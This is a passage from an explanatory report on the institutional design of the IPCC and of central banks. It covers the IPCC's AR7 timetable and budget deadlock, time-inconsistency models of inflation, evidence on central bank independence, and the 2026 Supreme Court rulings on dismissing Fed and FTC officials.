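Governments have continued to contest wording since then. Quartz reported that during the approval of the 2023 synthesis report, Saudi Arabia objected to naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and Norway tried to soften language on cutting emissions. China tried to remove a sentence on how quickly emissions must fall to keep warming to 1.5°C, though it was willing to leave the same numbers in a chart.

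Governments now argue over IPCC reports before the authors have written anything. After governments negotiated the outlines of the next reports in February 2025, the IPCC vice-chair Diana Ürge-Vorsatz complained that some delegates had challenged, replaced or deleted terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" (reported by the Hungarian news site Portfolio in *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek*, 2025). Cuts to an outline could do more harm than cuts to a summary, because authors may never write about an omitted topic, leaving readers no chapter section to consult.

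### No timetable for the Seventh Assessment

Governments began the Seventh Assessment in July 2023 and still have not agreed when to publish its three main reports. In the six earlier cycles, agreeing a timetable took between seven months and just under two years, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute. Governments have now failed to agree one at six meetings in a row, in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa.

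Governments disagree about whether the IPCC should finish its next three working group reports in time for the second global stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement, which is due to end in November 2028. The scientists who lead the working groups first proposed that governments approve the reports in May, June and July 2028. In Lima in October 2025, they offered a compromise that gave reviewers more time and moved the last approval to September. According to Asianet Newsable, Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus still wanted the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come out in 2029 when governments met in Addis Ababa a year later.

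The main argument for 2029 is workload, especially in poorer countries. Under the scientists' schedule, governments and experts would have to review drafts of different reports at the same time, which is harder for a small ministry than for a large one. A later date would also let authors consider more recent research. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, argues that researchers in developing countries need the extra time to complete and publish their studies.

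Supporters of a later date also object in principle to letting a political event set a scientific schedule. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia argued that the IPCC's mandate goes beyond informing the stocktake. India added that reports could not regularly be timed to the stocktakes, since no report from the next cycle could be ready for the third stocktake.

The countries that want all three reports in 2028 reply that an assessment is of little use after the decision it was meant to inform. IPCC rules also call for coordinating sessions with related international meetings as far as possible. Saint Kitts and Nevis denied that the schedule was rushed, pointing out that this cycle has fewer special reports than the last. Luxembourg argued that the pandemic had delayed the previous assessment, so the one before it offered a fairer comparison. The working-group leaders said they had deliberately overlapped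 the reviews so that experts could read the drafts side by side.

Each side claims to be protecting poorer countries, but the Least Developed Countries, a negotiating group of the world's poorest states, want the reports in time for the stocktake, as do many small island states. Zambia thought the 2028 date was possible if the IPCC avoided overlapping reviews and gave developing countries more support, and Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions. These positions weaken the claim that fairness requires waiting until 2029, though Kenya's complaint about workload is still real.

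More money could address part of that complaint. In Addis Ababa, governments discussed paying for two delegates from each eligible developing country instead of one. The IPCC's secretariat estimated this could raise the cost of completing the assessment by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*. The proposal failed along with the talks on the budget and timetable.

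Some of the countries asking for more time also have an interest in delay. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia told Carbon Brief that they resemble the group that has slowed negotiations on emission cuts elsewhere in the UN. *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes a letter in which ministers from 35 countries criticised "entrenched interests". Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, sees clear obstruction but also legitimate concerns about inclusion. That seems the fairest reading. Oil exporters would benefit if the stocktake went ahead without a new report on cutting emissions, but this motive explains Saudi Arabia's position much better than Kenya's.

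The dispute over the report timetable makes it harder for small countries to take part. The February 2025 session in Hangzhou ended more than 30 hours late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025*. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* reports that some small delegations had gone home by then and missed the final decisions. Only 106 of the 195 member governments attended the Bangkok session. Its draft agenda did not include the timetable, so some poorer countries stayed away and others sent delegates without authority to negotiate it. Saudi Arabia, India and others then insisted on adding it.

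By then, distrust had spread to routine business. Governments meeting in Bangkok could not approve the official records of their previous three sessions. Germany and France wanted the records to name the countries that had spoken. Saudi Arabia opposed counting how many countries supported each position, and India argued that the count did not matter because the IPCC works by consensus.

### The US withdrawal and the budget

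The United States had been the IPCC's largest funder. Its delegates stayed away from the Hangzhou meeting in 2025, as Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing* reported. Around the same time, NASA ended its contract for the technical support unit of Working Group III, whose American co-chair, Katherine Calvin, was NASA's chief scientist. A co-chair's government pays for the unit, so one government can leave a working group without staff. In January 2026, the Trump administration withdrew from the IPCC.

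The US withdrawal had put the IPCC's budget under heavy pressure by March, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). Inger Andersen, head of the UN Environment Programme, told delegates in Bangkok that the trust fund had also been spending more than it received for several years and would soon run out if this continued. A shortage would hurt the delegates and scientists from poorer countries whose participation both sides say they want to protect.

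The budget came to depend on the timetable because governments approve spending one year at a time. Until 2026 the competing schedules required much the same work, so governments could fund the next year without choosing between them. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, warned that this would no longer be possible in 2027, when the schedules put author meetings and reviews on different dates. On 16 October 2026 he suspended the Addis Ababa session without agreement on a timetable or a budget. Some delegates from developing countries and small islands had already left to catch their flights, and the Least Developed Countries supported his decision not to continue without them.

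Nearly 120 of the assessment's 664 authors then said in an open letter that they would keep working. When the session resumed online in December, the countries opposed to the 2028 date proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work. They gave up after China joined the majority, according to a French diplomatic source quoted in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*. On 4 December governments approved a 2027 budget of about 10 million Swiss francs. They postponed the decision on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, the Indian magazine Down To Earth reported.

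The deal allows work on every planned report to continue, but governments postponed funding for some meetings needed to prepare the main ones, according to UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч*. Another failure in Singapore would therefore favour the countries that want the 2029 date, because authors cannot finish on the earlier schedule if they cannot meet in time.

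The effect of a delay on climate policy is uncertain. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that even reports published in 2028 would arrive late in the stocktake. He expects the reports to increase the pressure on governments but not to change governments' basic interests. Negotiators could also use other sources, such as the UN Environment Programme's annual reports on the gap between promised and necessary emission cuts. But those reports lack the government approval that makes the IPCC's findings hard to dismiss.

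### The design behind the failures

The glacier error happened because the IPCC asked volunteers to check a very large literature and gave the people who wrote a disputed passage the last word on it. Better editing and a correction procedure can reduce such errors without changing who controls the IPCC. The sea-level range was low because the authors looked for a number they could all support. They could correct that themselves by describing an extreme outcome separately. The IPCC relied on RCP8.5 partly because its rules bar it from doing its own research and it works in cycles of five to eight years, so its authors inherit scenarios that other people designed years earlier.

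The deletions of 2014 and the present deadlock are harder to fix, because both come from governments' power over the IPCC. The consensus rule in effect gives each government a veto. Governments can usually resolve a dispute over a sentence by rewording or cutting the sentence, but they cannot resolve a dispute over whether a report comes out in 2028 or 2029 that way.

Majority voting on schedules and budgets would remove this veto, but the governments that use it would have to agree to give it up. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia and India instead asked that every decision, including procedural ones, require consensus. The Netherlands opposed any broader consensus requirement because it would make decisions even harder.

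## How central banks are insulated from politics, and whether it works

Governments keep a veto over the IPCC, but they give up control of an independent central bank by passing a law that makes it hard for ministers to overrule or dismiss the officials who run it. Low interest rates encourage people to borrow and spend, which raises employment for a while but later raises prices. Politicians therefore have a reason to want low rates, especially just before an election, as EconoFact, a website on economic research, points out.

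Part of the case for central bank independence is that politicians can be short-sighted. But time inconsistency would lead even a well-meaning government with a long time horizon to produce too much inflation. *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts* (González-Páramo, 2024) describes time inconsistency as the basic economic rationale for independence.

### Why nobody believes the promise

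Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described time inconsistency in 1977, using a flood plain as one example. A government that wants nobody to live there announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, paying for defences is better than letting the houses flood. People foresee this, so they build there despite the announcement.

Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the monetary version in 1983. Firms and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms sell, and firms hire more people. Unexpected inflation therefore raises output, while expected inflation only raises prices. Economists often write the government's problem as a loss that it tries to keep as small as possible:

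Loss = ½π² + ½λ(b(π − πᵉ) − k)²

- π is inflation, in per cent a year.
- πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages.
- b is how much output rises, in per cent, for each point of unexpected inflation.
- k is how far above its normal level the government would like output to be, in per cent.
- λ is how much the government cares about missing its output goal, compared with missing zero inflation.

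Suppose λ is 0.5, b is 1 and k is 4. The government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it. If it keeps the promise, output stays 4% short of the goal and the loss is 4. If it breaks the promise, its best choice is inflation of 1.33%, which lifts output by 1.33%. The loss then falls to 2.67, so the government has a reason to break the promise.

Workers and firms can anticipate this. If they expect 1.33% and set wages to match, that rate no longer surprises anyone, and the government's best choice rises to 1.78%. If they expect 1.78%, it rises to 1.93%. The process stops at 2%, where, to the government, the harm from slightly more inflation equals the benefit of the extra output. Output is then back at its normal level and the loss is 6, which is worse than if the government had been unable to break its promise. Delivering zero inflation while everyone expected 2% would be worse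 still, because output would fall 2% below normal and the loss would be 9.

The general answer comes from setting the derivative of the loss with respect to π to zero while holding πᵉ fixed, which gives π + λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0. Because the government cannot systematically fool people, they expect the inflation they get, so π = πᵉ and inflation equals λbk. Here that is 0.5 × 1 × 4, or 2%.

In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed solving this by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. A banker whose λ is 0.1 produces inflation of only 0.4%, with output no lower than before. The table uses the government's λ of 0.5 to calculate every loss.

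| Case | Inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the government keeps it | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| People believe the promise and the government breaks it | 1.33% | 1.33% | 2.67 |
| Nobody believes the promise | 2% | 0% | 6 |
| A banker with λ = 0.1 decides | 0.4% | 0% | 4.08 |

This banker does less to limit the fall in output during a recession. If an oil shock would otherwise cut output by 3%, a government with a λ of 0.5 would let inflation rise by one percentage point, and output would fall by only 2%. Rogoff's banker would let inflation rise by about a quarter of a point, and output would fall by 2.7%. A government can therefore choose a banker who dislikes inflation too much.

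A government that cannot keep a promise about inflation may also fail to keep a promise to leave the central bank alone. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) opens with a children's story in which Frog and Toad try to stop eating cookies. Frog puts the cookies in a box, ties it with string and leaves it on a high shelf, but at each step Toad points out that they could undo what Frog has done. Politicians can likewise repeal a central-bank law, but doing so takes time and votes, and people notice.

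### The legal protections

A narrow mandate limits what politicians can ask for. If the law makes price stability the main goal, the central bank can cite it when a minister wants cheap loans for a favoured industry. Cukierman and colleagues studied 72 countries and found that only West Germany and the Philippines had an unequivocal mandate of this kind. US law makes employment a goal alongside stable prices, so a president can argue that the Federal Reserve is neglecting jobs.

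A measurable goal also makes it easier to hold the bank to account. In *Central Bank Independence* (2026), Carolyn Wilkins, who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argues that instrument independence has to come with a clear public mandate and "hard accountability". Inflation figures come out often enough for a central bank to explain its misses as they happen. Many central banks also try to prevent financial crises, but their results there are much harder to judge, because success means that no crisis occurs and the losses from a mistake may not appear for years.

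The members also need protection from dismissal. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve for up to 14 years, and the president can remove them only "for cause". That limit came before the US Supreme Court in 2026. In practice, it depends on courts enforcing it and on governors contesting a dismissal rather than resigning.

Central banks usually have their own income, so a legislature cannot punish an unpopular decision by cutting their budget. The Fed covers its costs mainly with interest on the bonds it owns, and in normal years it pays the rest to the Treasury.

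Many laws also restrict central bank lending to the government. If ministers could borrow freely from the central bank, they could pay for deficits with newly created money and cause inflation whatever the bank's committee thought. EU law therefore forbids the European Central Bank to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them. The bank may still buy bonds from investors, which makes it cheaper for governments to borrow. The Fed's holdings of securities grew from about $800 billion in 2005 to $6.4 trillion in 2025, according to FinRegRag's *Central Bank Independence*, an opinion piece that wants Congress to cap such purchases. Adam Posen, then on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, discussed concerns about bond purchases in a 2010 speech, *When Central Banks Buy Bonds*. Its subtitle, "Independence and the Power to Say No", suggests a better test of independence than the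 size of the purchases, namely whether the bank could have refused to make them, although outsiders can rarely tell.

Central banks differ in whether they publish individual votes. The Fed and the Bank of England name the members who dissent, which makes it harder for a chair to push through a politically convenient decision unnoticed. The European Central Bank does not publish individual votes, partly because its policymakers come from different countries and might face pressure at home.

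### How long it takes to replace a majority

Staggered terms delay a new government's control over a board. If a board has *n* seats and each term lasts *T* years, one seat falls vacant every *T*/*n* years, so *m* seats take *m* × *T*/*n* years to fall vacant.

The Fed has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, and one term ends every two years, in January of even-numbered years. A president therefore gets two scheduled vacancies in a four-year term, and a two-term president gets the fourth, which completes a majority, in the eighth year. A board of five with staggered five-year terms, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, has a vacancy every year, so a president can appoint a majority in three years.

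| Board | Time between vacancies | Vacancies in four years | Time to fill a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven members, 14-year terms | 2 years | 2 | 8 years |
| Seven members who leave after 7 years on average | 1 year | 4 | 4 years |
| Five members, 5-year terms | 1 year | 4 | 3 years |

Resignations shorten the delay, as the middle row shows. If Fed governors served seven years on average, a president could replace a majority in a single term. The effect is the same whether governors leave for better-paid work or because the president has made their lives unpleasant. Resignations also help only the president in office at the time, who may get several vacancies to fill at once.

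The law has little influence on how long central bank governors stay in office. When Cukierman and colleagues compared governors' turnover with the length of their legal terms, the legal term and the decade together explained about 7% of the variation in turnover. Argentina's governors had a four-year term, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Between 1950 and 1989 they lasted about 13 months on average.

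The makeup of the Fed's interest-rate committee also protects it. Five of the committee's 12 votes belong to heads of regional reserve banks, whom the president does not appoint, so four governors loyal to the president could still be outvoted on rates. But the board must approve the regional heads' appointment and reappointment, so a president who controlled the board could eventually gain influence over those seats too.

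### Scoring a central bank

Cukierman and colleagues compared countries by scoring their central-bank laws in force between 1950 and 1989 on 16 questions, each from 0 (least independence) to 1 (most). For example, a governor's term of over eight years scores 1 and a four-year term scores 0.25. They combined the 16 scores into eight and took a weighted average. The calculation for the Federal Reserve in the 1980s is as follows.

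| Part of the law | Weight | Mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chair's term, appointment, dismissal and other jobs | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.088 |
| Who decides policy and the bank's role in the budget | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.020 |
| Objectives | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| Limits on direct loans to the government | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.150 |
| Limits on lending through securities | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| Who sets the terms of lending | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
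| Who may borrow | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| Other rules on lending | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.042 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.48** |

The Fed ranked fifth for independence among the central banks of 21 industrial countries. West Germany came first with 0.69, Britain scored 0.27, and Belgium and Norway came last with 0.17. Nearly two-thirds of the Fed's score comes from limits on lending.

Some of the marks are debatable. The researchers gave the Fed 0 for dismissal, the mark for laws that let the executive dismiss the bank's head unconditionally. US law protects governors from dismissal without cause but does not say whether a president can demote the chair to an ordinary governor. If the researchers had given the Fed 0.83, the mark for a head who can be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to policy, its total would be 0.52. The index therefore gives little weight to a protection that matters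 a great deal in American arguments about the Fed. Cukierman and colleagues also used their judgement to set the weights, choosing the ones they found most plausible, though equal weights produced similar results. *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (2024), an International Monetary Fund paper, bases its weights on a survey.

A larger problem is that the index describes the law, which can differ from practice. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often governors changed and sent a questionnaire to monetary specialists, getting usable answers for 23 countries. The three measures were largely unrelated. West Germany came first on the questionnaire as well, but Costa Rica came second, with average inflation above 20%.

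### Independence and inflation across countries

The best-known evidence for independence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared 16 mostly rich countries. Inflation was higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. SUERF's *Central bank independence and inflation* (2023), a note from a European network of financial economists, describes this correlation as nearly perfect for 1955–1988. Growth, unemployment and real interest rates hardly differed, as the time-inconsistency model predicts when a more inflation-averse banker takes over.

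Cukierman and colleagues found a more modest effect in industrial countries. They estimated that moving from Belgium's score to West Germany's goes with inflation about three percentage points lower. Japan was one exception. It scored 0.18 but had inflation of about 3% in the 1980s, because its finance ministry, which strongly influenced the central bank, was itself determined to keep inflation low.

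Most of the effect on inflation came from limits on lending to the government. The rules on appointing and dismissing the governor, on who decides policy, and on objectives added nothing statistically significant. This weakens the case for copying long terms and for-cause removal into another field. However, countries that protect their central bank in one way often protect it in others, so the effects are hard to separate. Later research with more countries has also linked the other rules to lower inflation.

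In developing countries, the legal index did not predict inflation. The turnover of governors did, but turnover and inflation seem to cause each other. Cukierman and colleagues found that frequent changes of governor in one decade went with higher inflation in the next, and that high inflation went with more changes of governor. High inflation damages a central bank's reputation, which makes it easier for ministers to replace the governor with someone more compliant.

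Posen disputes that legal independence keeps inflation low, even in rich countries. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), he argues that central banks are independent, and inflation is low, where the financial industry opposes inflation and has the political influence to defend the bank. (A similar argument would attribute West Germany's low inflation to voters' memory of the hyperinflation of 1923.) If Posen is right, a country that copies the Bundesbank's law without similar political support will not get inflation as low as Germany's.

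Posen could not observe bankers' influence directly, so he inferred it from national institutions. He expected banks to be more united against inflation where the same firms did every kind of financial business. He expected the same where the central bank did not supervise banks, because supervision gave them other reasons to quarrel with it. He also expected their lobbying to work better in federal countries and in legislatures with few parties. He tested this on 17 industrial countries between 1950 and 1989, then on a larger sample that included 15 developing ones. He concluded that differences in the financial sector's opposition to inflation explained both central bank independence and inflation rates. These measures are indirect, and a federal constitution affects much besides the influence of banks.

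Posen's evidence on unemployment is harder to dismiss. If independence makes a promise of low inflation believable, an independent bank should be able to reduce inflation with less unemployment, because people will quickly accept smaller wage rises. Posen cites several studies, including his own, in which unemployment rose by at least as much under independent central banks, and apparently by more. Independence may therefore work less by changing what people expect than by allowing a bank to continue with a painful policy. In that case the bank needs political allies, because the policy hurts some people. He thinks a central bank needs both legal powers and a group willing to defend them.

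Results also vary a good deal between studies. VoxEU's *Central bank independence and transparency* repeated the test with the 1992 index and a newer one, and found a link that was "puzzlingly weak or non-existent". *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010), a meta-analysis of 59 studies, found significant publication bias, meaning that journals had been more likely to print some results than others, but it still found a genuine effect on inflation after allowing for this. The working-paper version reports that the result for rich countries depends on the index and the period. *Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies* (Iwasaki and Uegaki, 2015) pooled 282 estimates and also found that more independence went with lower inflation, both in formerly communist countries and elsewhere.

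The meta-analyses are good evidence that the correlation is real but much weaker evidence against Posen's argument, because combining studies does not help if most of them omit the same underlying cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly criticizes the statistical work, saying it may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation.

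### What Nixon's pressure did to prices

Another approach is to follow one country over time. The Fed's legal score was 0.48 in every period that Cukierman and colleagues examined, from the 1950s to the 1980s, even though its relations with presidents changed a great deal. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to count more than 800 meetings and calls between presidents and Fed officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six.

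A president may call the Fed's chair just to ask about the economy, so Drechsel needed a case where the purpose was clearly political. He chose late 1971, when Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election. Nixon had appointed his friend and adviser Arthur Burns as chair, and joked at the swearing-in that he hoped Burns would independently conclude "that my views are the ones that should be followed". White House tapes record Nixon pressing for more money in the economy. Burns wrote in his diary that the president would "do anything to be reelected", and later recorded reassuring him about the money supply.

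The Fed's voting record fits this account. Between February 1970 and the election, members of its interest-rate committee dissented 22 times, 20 of them in favor of tighter policy. After the election, until Nixon resigned in 1974, 12 of 17 dissents were for easier policy. Burns's colleagues evidently thought policy was too loose before the election.

Drechsel then estimated a statistical model of how interest rates, prices, output, government finances and contacts with the Fed move together. He defined political pressure as a change that raises contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and assumed it was the main reason for the surge in contacts in late 1971. In the model, enough pressure to produce ten extra contacts in a quarter lowers interest rates by about one percentage point and leaves prices about 4% higher after several years.

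Nixon and Burns had 34 contacts in six months. In Drechsel's model, ten contacts raise the price level by 4% after a decade. Drechsel scales this up to 17 contacts, half the Nixon number, and gets a price level about 7% higher, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra inflation a year. Drechsel found little sign that output rose, and found that pressure raised expected inflation more than an ordinary interest rate cut does. This fits the time-inconsistency model, since people who see the president pressuring the Fed have good reason to expect higher prices.

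The 7% is a rough estimate. An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, put it above 8%. The calculation treats all 17 contacts as pressure, and the range of plausible effects on prices is wide. Drechsel also assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so his finding concerns how large and lasting the rise is. Without the assumption about 1971, the estimated effect on prices is close to zero after three quarters and very uncertain. The result depends on his reading of what happened between Nixon and Burns, which some historians dispute. Robert Hetzel accepts that Nixon applied pressure but argues that Burns blamed inflation on causes such as union power, and so might have kept policy loose anyway.

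Nixon also ended the dollar's link to gold in August 1971, which could have raised prices by itself. Drechsel checked this by estimating the effect of a general inflationary shock in 1971 without the data on contacts, and found only a short-lived rise in prices. His main results were similar when he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s. But US prices doubled between 1971 and 1981, so an effect of 7% would mean that most of that decade's inflation had other causes.

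## Criticism of central banks and the dispute over the Federal Reserve

Central bank independence may keep inflation down, but it also lets unelected officials make decisions that affect everyone's wealth and jobs. Critics have objected to this for two centuries. Since 2025 a US president has gone further by trying to replace Federal Reserve officials, which has tested the bank's legal protections.

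### Four complaints about central banks

In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States, an early central bank, because he refused "to make the rich richer and the potent more powerful". Chief Justice John Roberts recounts in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), one of two rulings on dismissals described below, that voters re-elected Jackson and the bank came to an end.

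Today the same complaint is mostly about bond purchases. When a central bank buys bonds, bonds, shares and houses tend to rise in price, which benefits their owners. In 2012 the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that the richest 5% of British households held 40% of household financial assets outside pension funds. Purchases can also cost taxpayers money. The Fed pays commercial banks interest on the money it created to buy bonds, and after it raised rates in 2022 those payments exceeded its income. By the end of 2024 it had lost more than $200 billion, which it has to make up before it resumes its normal payments to the Treasury.

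Defenders reply that every interest-rate decision helps some people and hurts others, and that the fair comparison is with what would have happened otherwise. In 2018 three Bank of England economists, Philip Bunn, Alice Pugh and Chris Yeates, made that comparison for Britain. They found that low rates and bond purchases had protected jobs and had raised rich and poor households' wealth by similar percentages, though the rich gained far more in pounds. This is a decent answer to the charge of favouritism, but it doesn't settle who should make the choice. In Britain the Treasury authorises the purchases and covers any loss, so an elected minister shares the responsibility, whereas the Fed can buy government bonds without anyone else's approval.

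Critics also complain that central banks keep taking on new tasks. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Trump v. Cook*, lists powers that Congress has given the Fed since creating it in 1913, such as regulating some nonbank financial companies and fining banks up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules. Climate policy has been more controversial. In 2021 the British government told the Bank of England to take account of the move to net zero emissions, and in 2022 the European Central Bank began to favour companies with better climate records when buying corporate bonds.

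Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, answered this criticism in a speech in Stockholm in January 2023. He argued that a central bank keeps its independence by sticking to its own job, and that the Fed would not become a "climate policymaker" unless Congress passed a law. This approach works better for climate, which a central bank can leave to others, than for financial stability. A central bank that lends to banks in a panic needs to know which of them are sound, so it will want some part in supervising them.

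The third complaint is about competence. In March 2021 the typical Fed policymaker expected inflation of 2.4% that year. Actual inflation was above 5%, and the Fed was still buying bonds in early 2022. US consumer prices rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022, and British inflation reached 11.1% that October. Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and found some of its software badly out of date, although the Bank's forecasts had been no worse than those of comparable institutions.

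Most private forecasters made the same mistake, and nobody has shown that finance ministers would have done better. Independence is supposed to let a bank raise rates when that is unpopular, and central banks did so in 2022, though late. US inflation had fallen to 3% by June 2023, with unemployment still below 4%. That fits the theory that people who trust a central bank will quickly accept smaller wage rises, but supply chains were also recovering and energy prices were falling, which would have lowered inflation anyway. By late 2026 US inflation was again a persistent worry.

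Finally, critics think central banks are too close to the industry they oversee. Commercial banks own the Fed's 12 regional banks and elect most of their directors. Greg Becker, chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised his bank, until the bank failed in March 2023. The Fed's defenders point out that such directors have no say in supervision, and that since 2010 those who represent commercial banks have had no vote on who leads a regional Fed bank. But if Adam Posen is right that central banks owe their independence to the financial industry's support, reforms that limit bankers' role could weaken that independence.

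### Why one measurable target helps

Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank of England until 2013, considers these complaints in *Unelected Power* (2018). In his view, a legislature should hand a task to officials it cannot easily control only if it can state the goal clearly and monitor the result. Society should also broadly agree on the goal, and the officials should not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses. Keeping inflation near 2% comes fairly close to meeting these conditions.

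When British inflation is more than one percentage point away from its target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. Governor Andrew Bailey had to write such letters repeatedly after inflation passed 3% in 2021. The target did not prevent the miss, but it made the miss visible, so the government did not have to rely on the Bank's own assessment of its performance. There is no equivalent letter for financial stability, because nobody has said how safe the financial system should be. Tucker proposes that elected politicians set a standard for that, such as how severe a shock the system must survive, and that each of a central bank's tasks go to a separate committee.

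The Fed's officials also have to decide how much employment to give up for stable prices (the λ of the earlier model), because Congress did not rank the two goals. A governor can use economic expertise to estimate roughly how many jobs a rate rise will eliminate, but not to decide how many jobs are worth giving up to lower inflation by a point.

### The cases against Cook and Powell

President Trump wanted lower interest rates than the Fed would set. In August 2025 he tried to fire Lisa Cook, an economist President Biden had appointed to its board of governors, whose term runs until 2038. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111 years.

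On 20 August William Pulte, a Trump ally who ran the federal housing finance agency, posted a letter online accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. Less than half an hour later Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!", and on 25 August he told her by letter that she was dismissed. In the summer of 2021, before she joined the Fed, Cook had signed mortgages on a home in Michigan and another in Georgia two weeks apart. According to Thomas's dissent, she stated in both that the property would be her principal residence, which often gets a borrower a lower rate. The Washington Examiner's *Fed governor Lisa Cook defends herself against mortgage fraud allegations* reports that her lawyers call this an "inadvertent error". No court has considered whether it was fraud.

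Cook sued. A district judge ordered the Fed to keep her in office while the case continued, and the higher courts left that order in place, so she kept voting on interest rates.

The administration used a criminal investigation against Powell. In January 2026 he disclosed that the Justice Department had served subpoenas on the Fed and threatened to indict him over his testimony to Congress about the renovation of its headquarters. The ABA Journal reported the allegation that he had misled Congress. Powell denied it and accused Trump of trying to take control of the central bank. A rule that officials can be removed only for cause does little to protect them from a criminal investigation, which can wear them down even if it doesn't lead to charges and could later be cited as cause for dismissal.

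### The end of protection for most agencies

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided Cook's case and another dismissal case, that of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By law, a president could remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of these, and told her that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

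Her defence relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Court upheld the same protection for the same commission. The justices reasoned that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or a court and was not executive power. Roberts rejected this reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which overruled the 1935 decision by six votes to three. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates and penalises companies, and sues them in federal court. Roberts argues that all of this is executive power, that the Constitution gives this power to the president alone, and that the president must therefore be able to dismiss the people who exercise it.

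Roberts also argued on democratic grounds that if a president can dismiss regulators, voters know whom to blame for bad regulation. Regulators whom a president can't dismiss are still subject to politics, he wrote, because they often come under the influence of Congress instead. This is a serious objection to independent agencies, although voters must judge a president on everything with a single vote, and they can't punish a president in a second term. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that neither the people, Congress nor the Constitution had given the president such power, the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court* reported.

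According to Fritze and Cole's *Takeaways from the Supreme Court’s decisions expanding Trump’s firing power*, *Humphrey's Executor* had protected about two dozen agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the National Transportation Safety Board. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to apply to commissions that can issue binding regulations, decide claims or bring cases in federal court. Roberts left open the possibility that offices without executive power could keep their protection, and cited an older case that distinguished powers to investigate and inform from the power to sue. A body that only assesses evidence might therefore keep its protection in the United States, while one that enforces standards probably would not.

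### Why the Court kept the Fed apart

Roberts also wrote the opinion in Cook's case, which she won five to four. Only he and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

Roberts treated the Fed differently for historical reasons. In 1791 the first Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States, which the government partly owned but private shareholders controlled. Alexander Hamilton, who designed it, had argued that even a suspicion of political control would ruin the bank's credit. When Congress chartered the Second Bank in 1816, it let the president appoint only five of the 25 directors. Roberts concluded that the founding generation did not want politicians to interfere with monetary policy, and that the Fed continues this tradition. He also noted that the Fed sets its own budget, and that representatives of its privately owned regional banks share in setting its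 policies. Jackson attacked the Second Bank for its private control, and critics now make a similar complaint about the Fed, but Roberts treated private control as a point in the Fed's favour.

Thomas thought the comparison with the early banks was wrong. He noted that those banks did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks, and that the Fed's architects had modeled it on the German Reichsbank because they thought the American tradition was defective. Justice Amy Coney Barrett found the ruling in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, and asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. She also objected that the Court had ruled on the constitutionality of the Fed's protection, which the government had not challenged.

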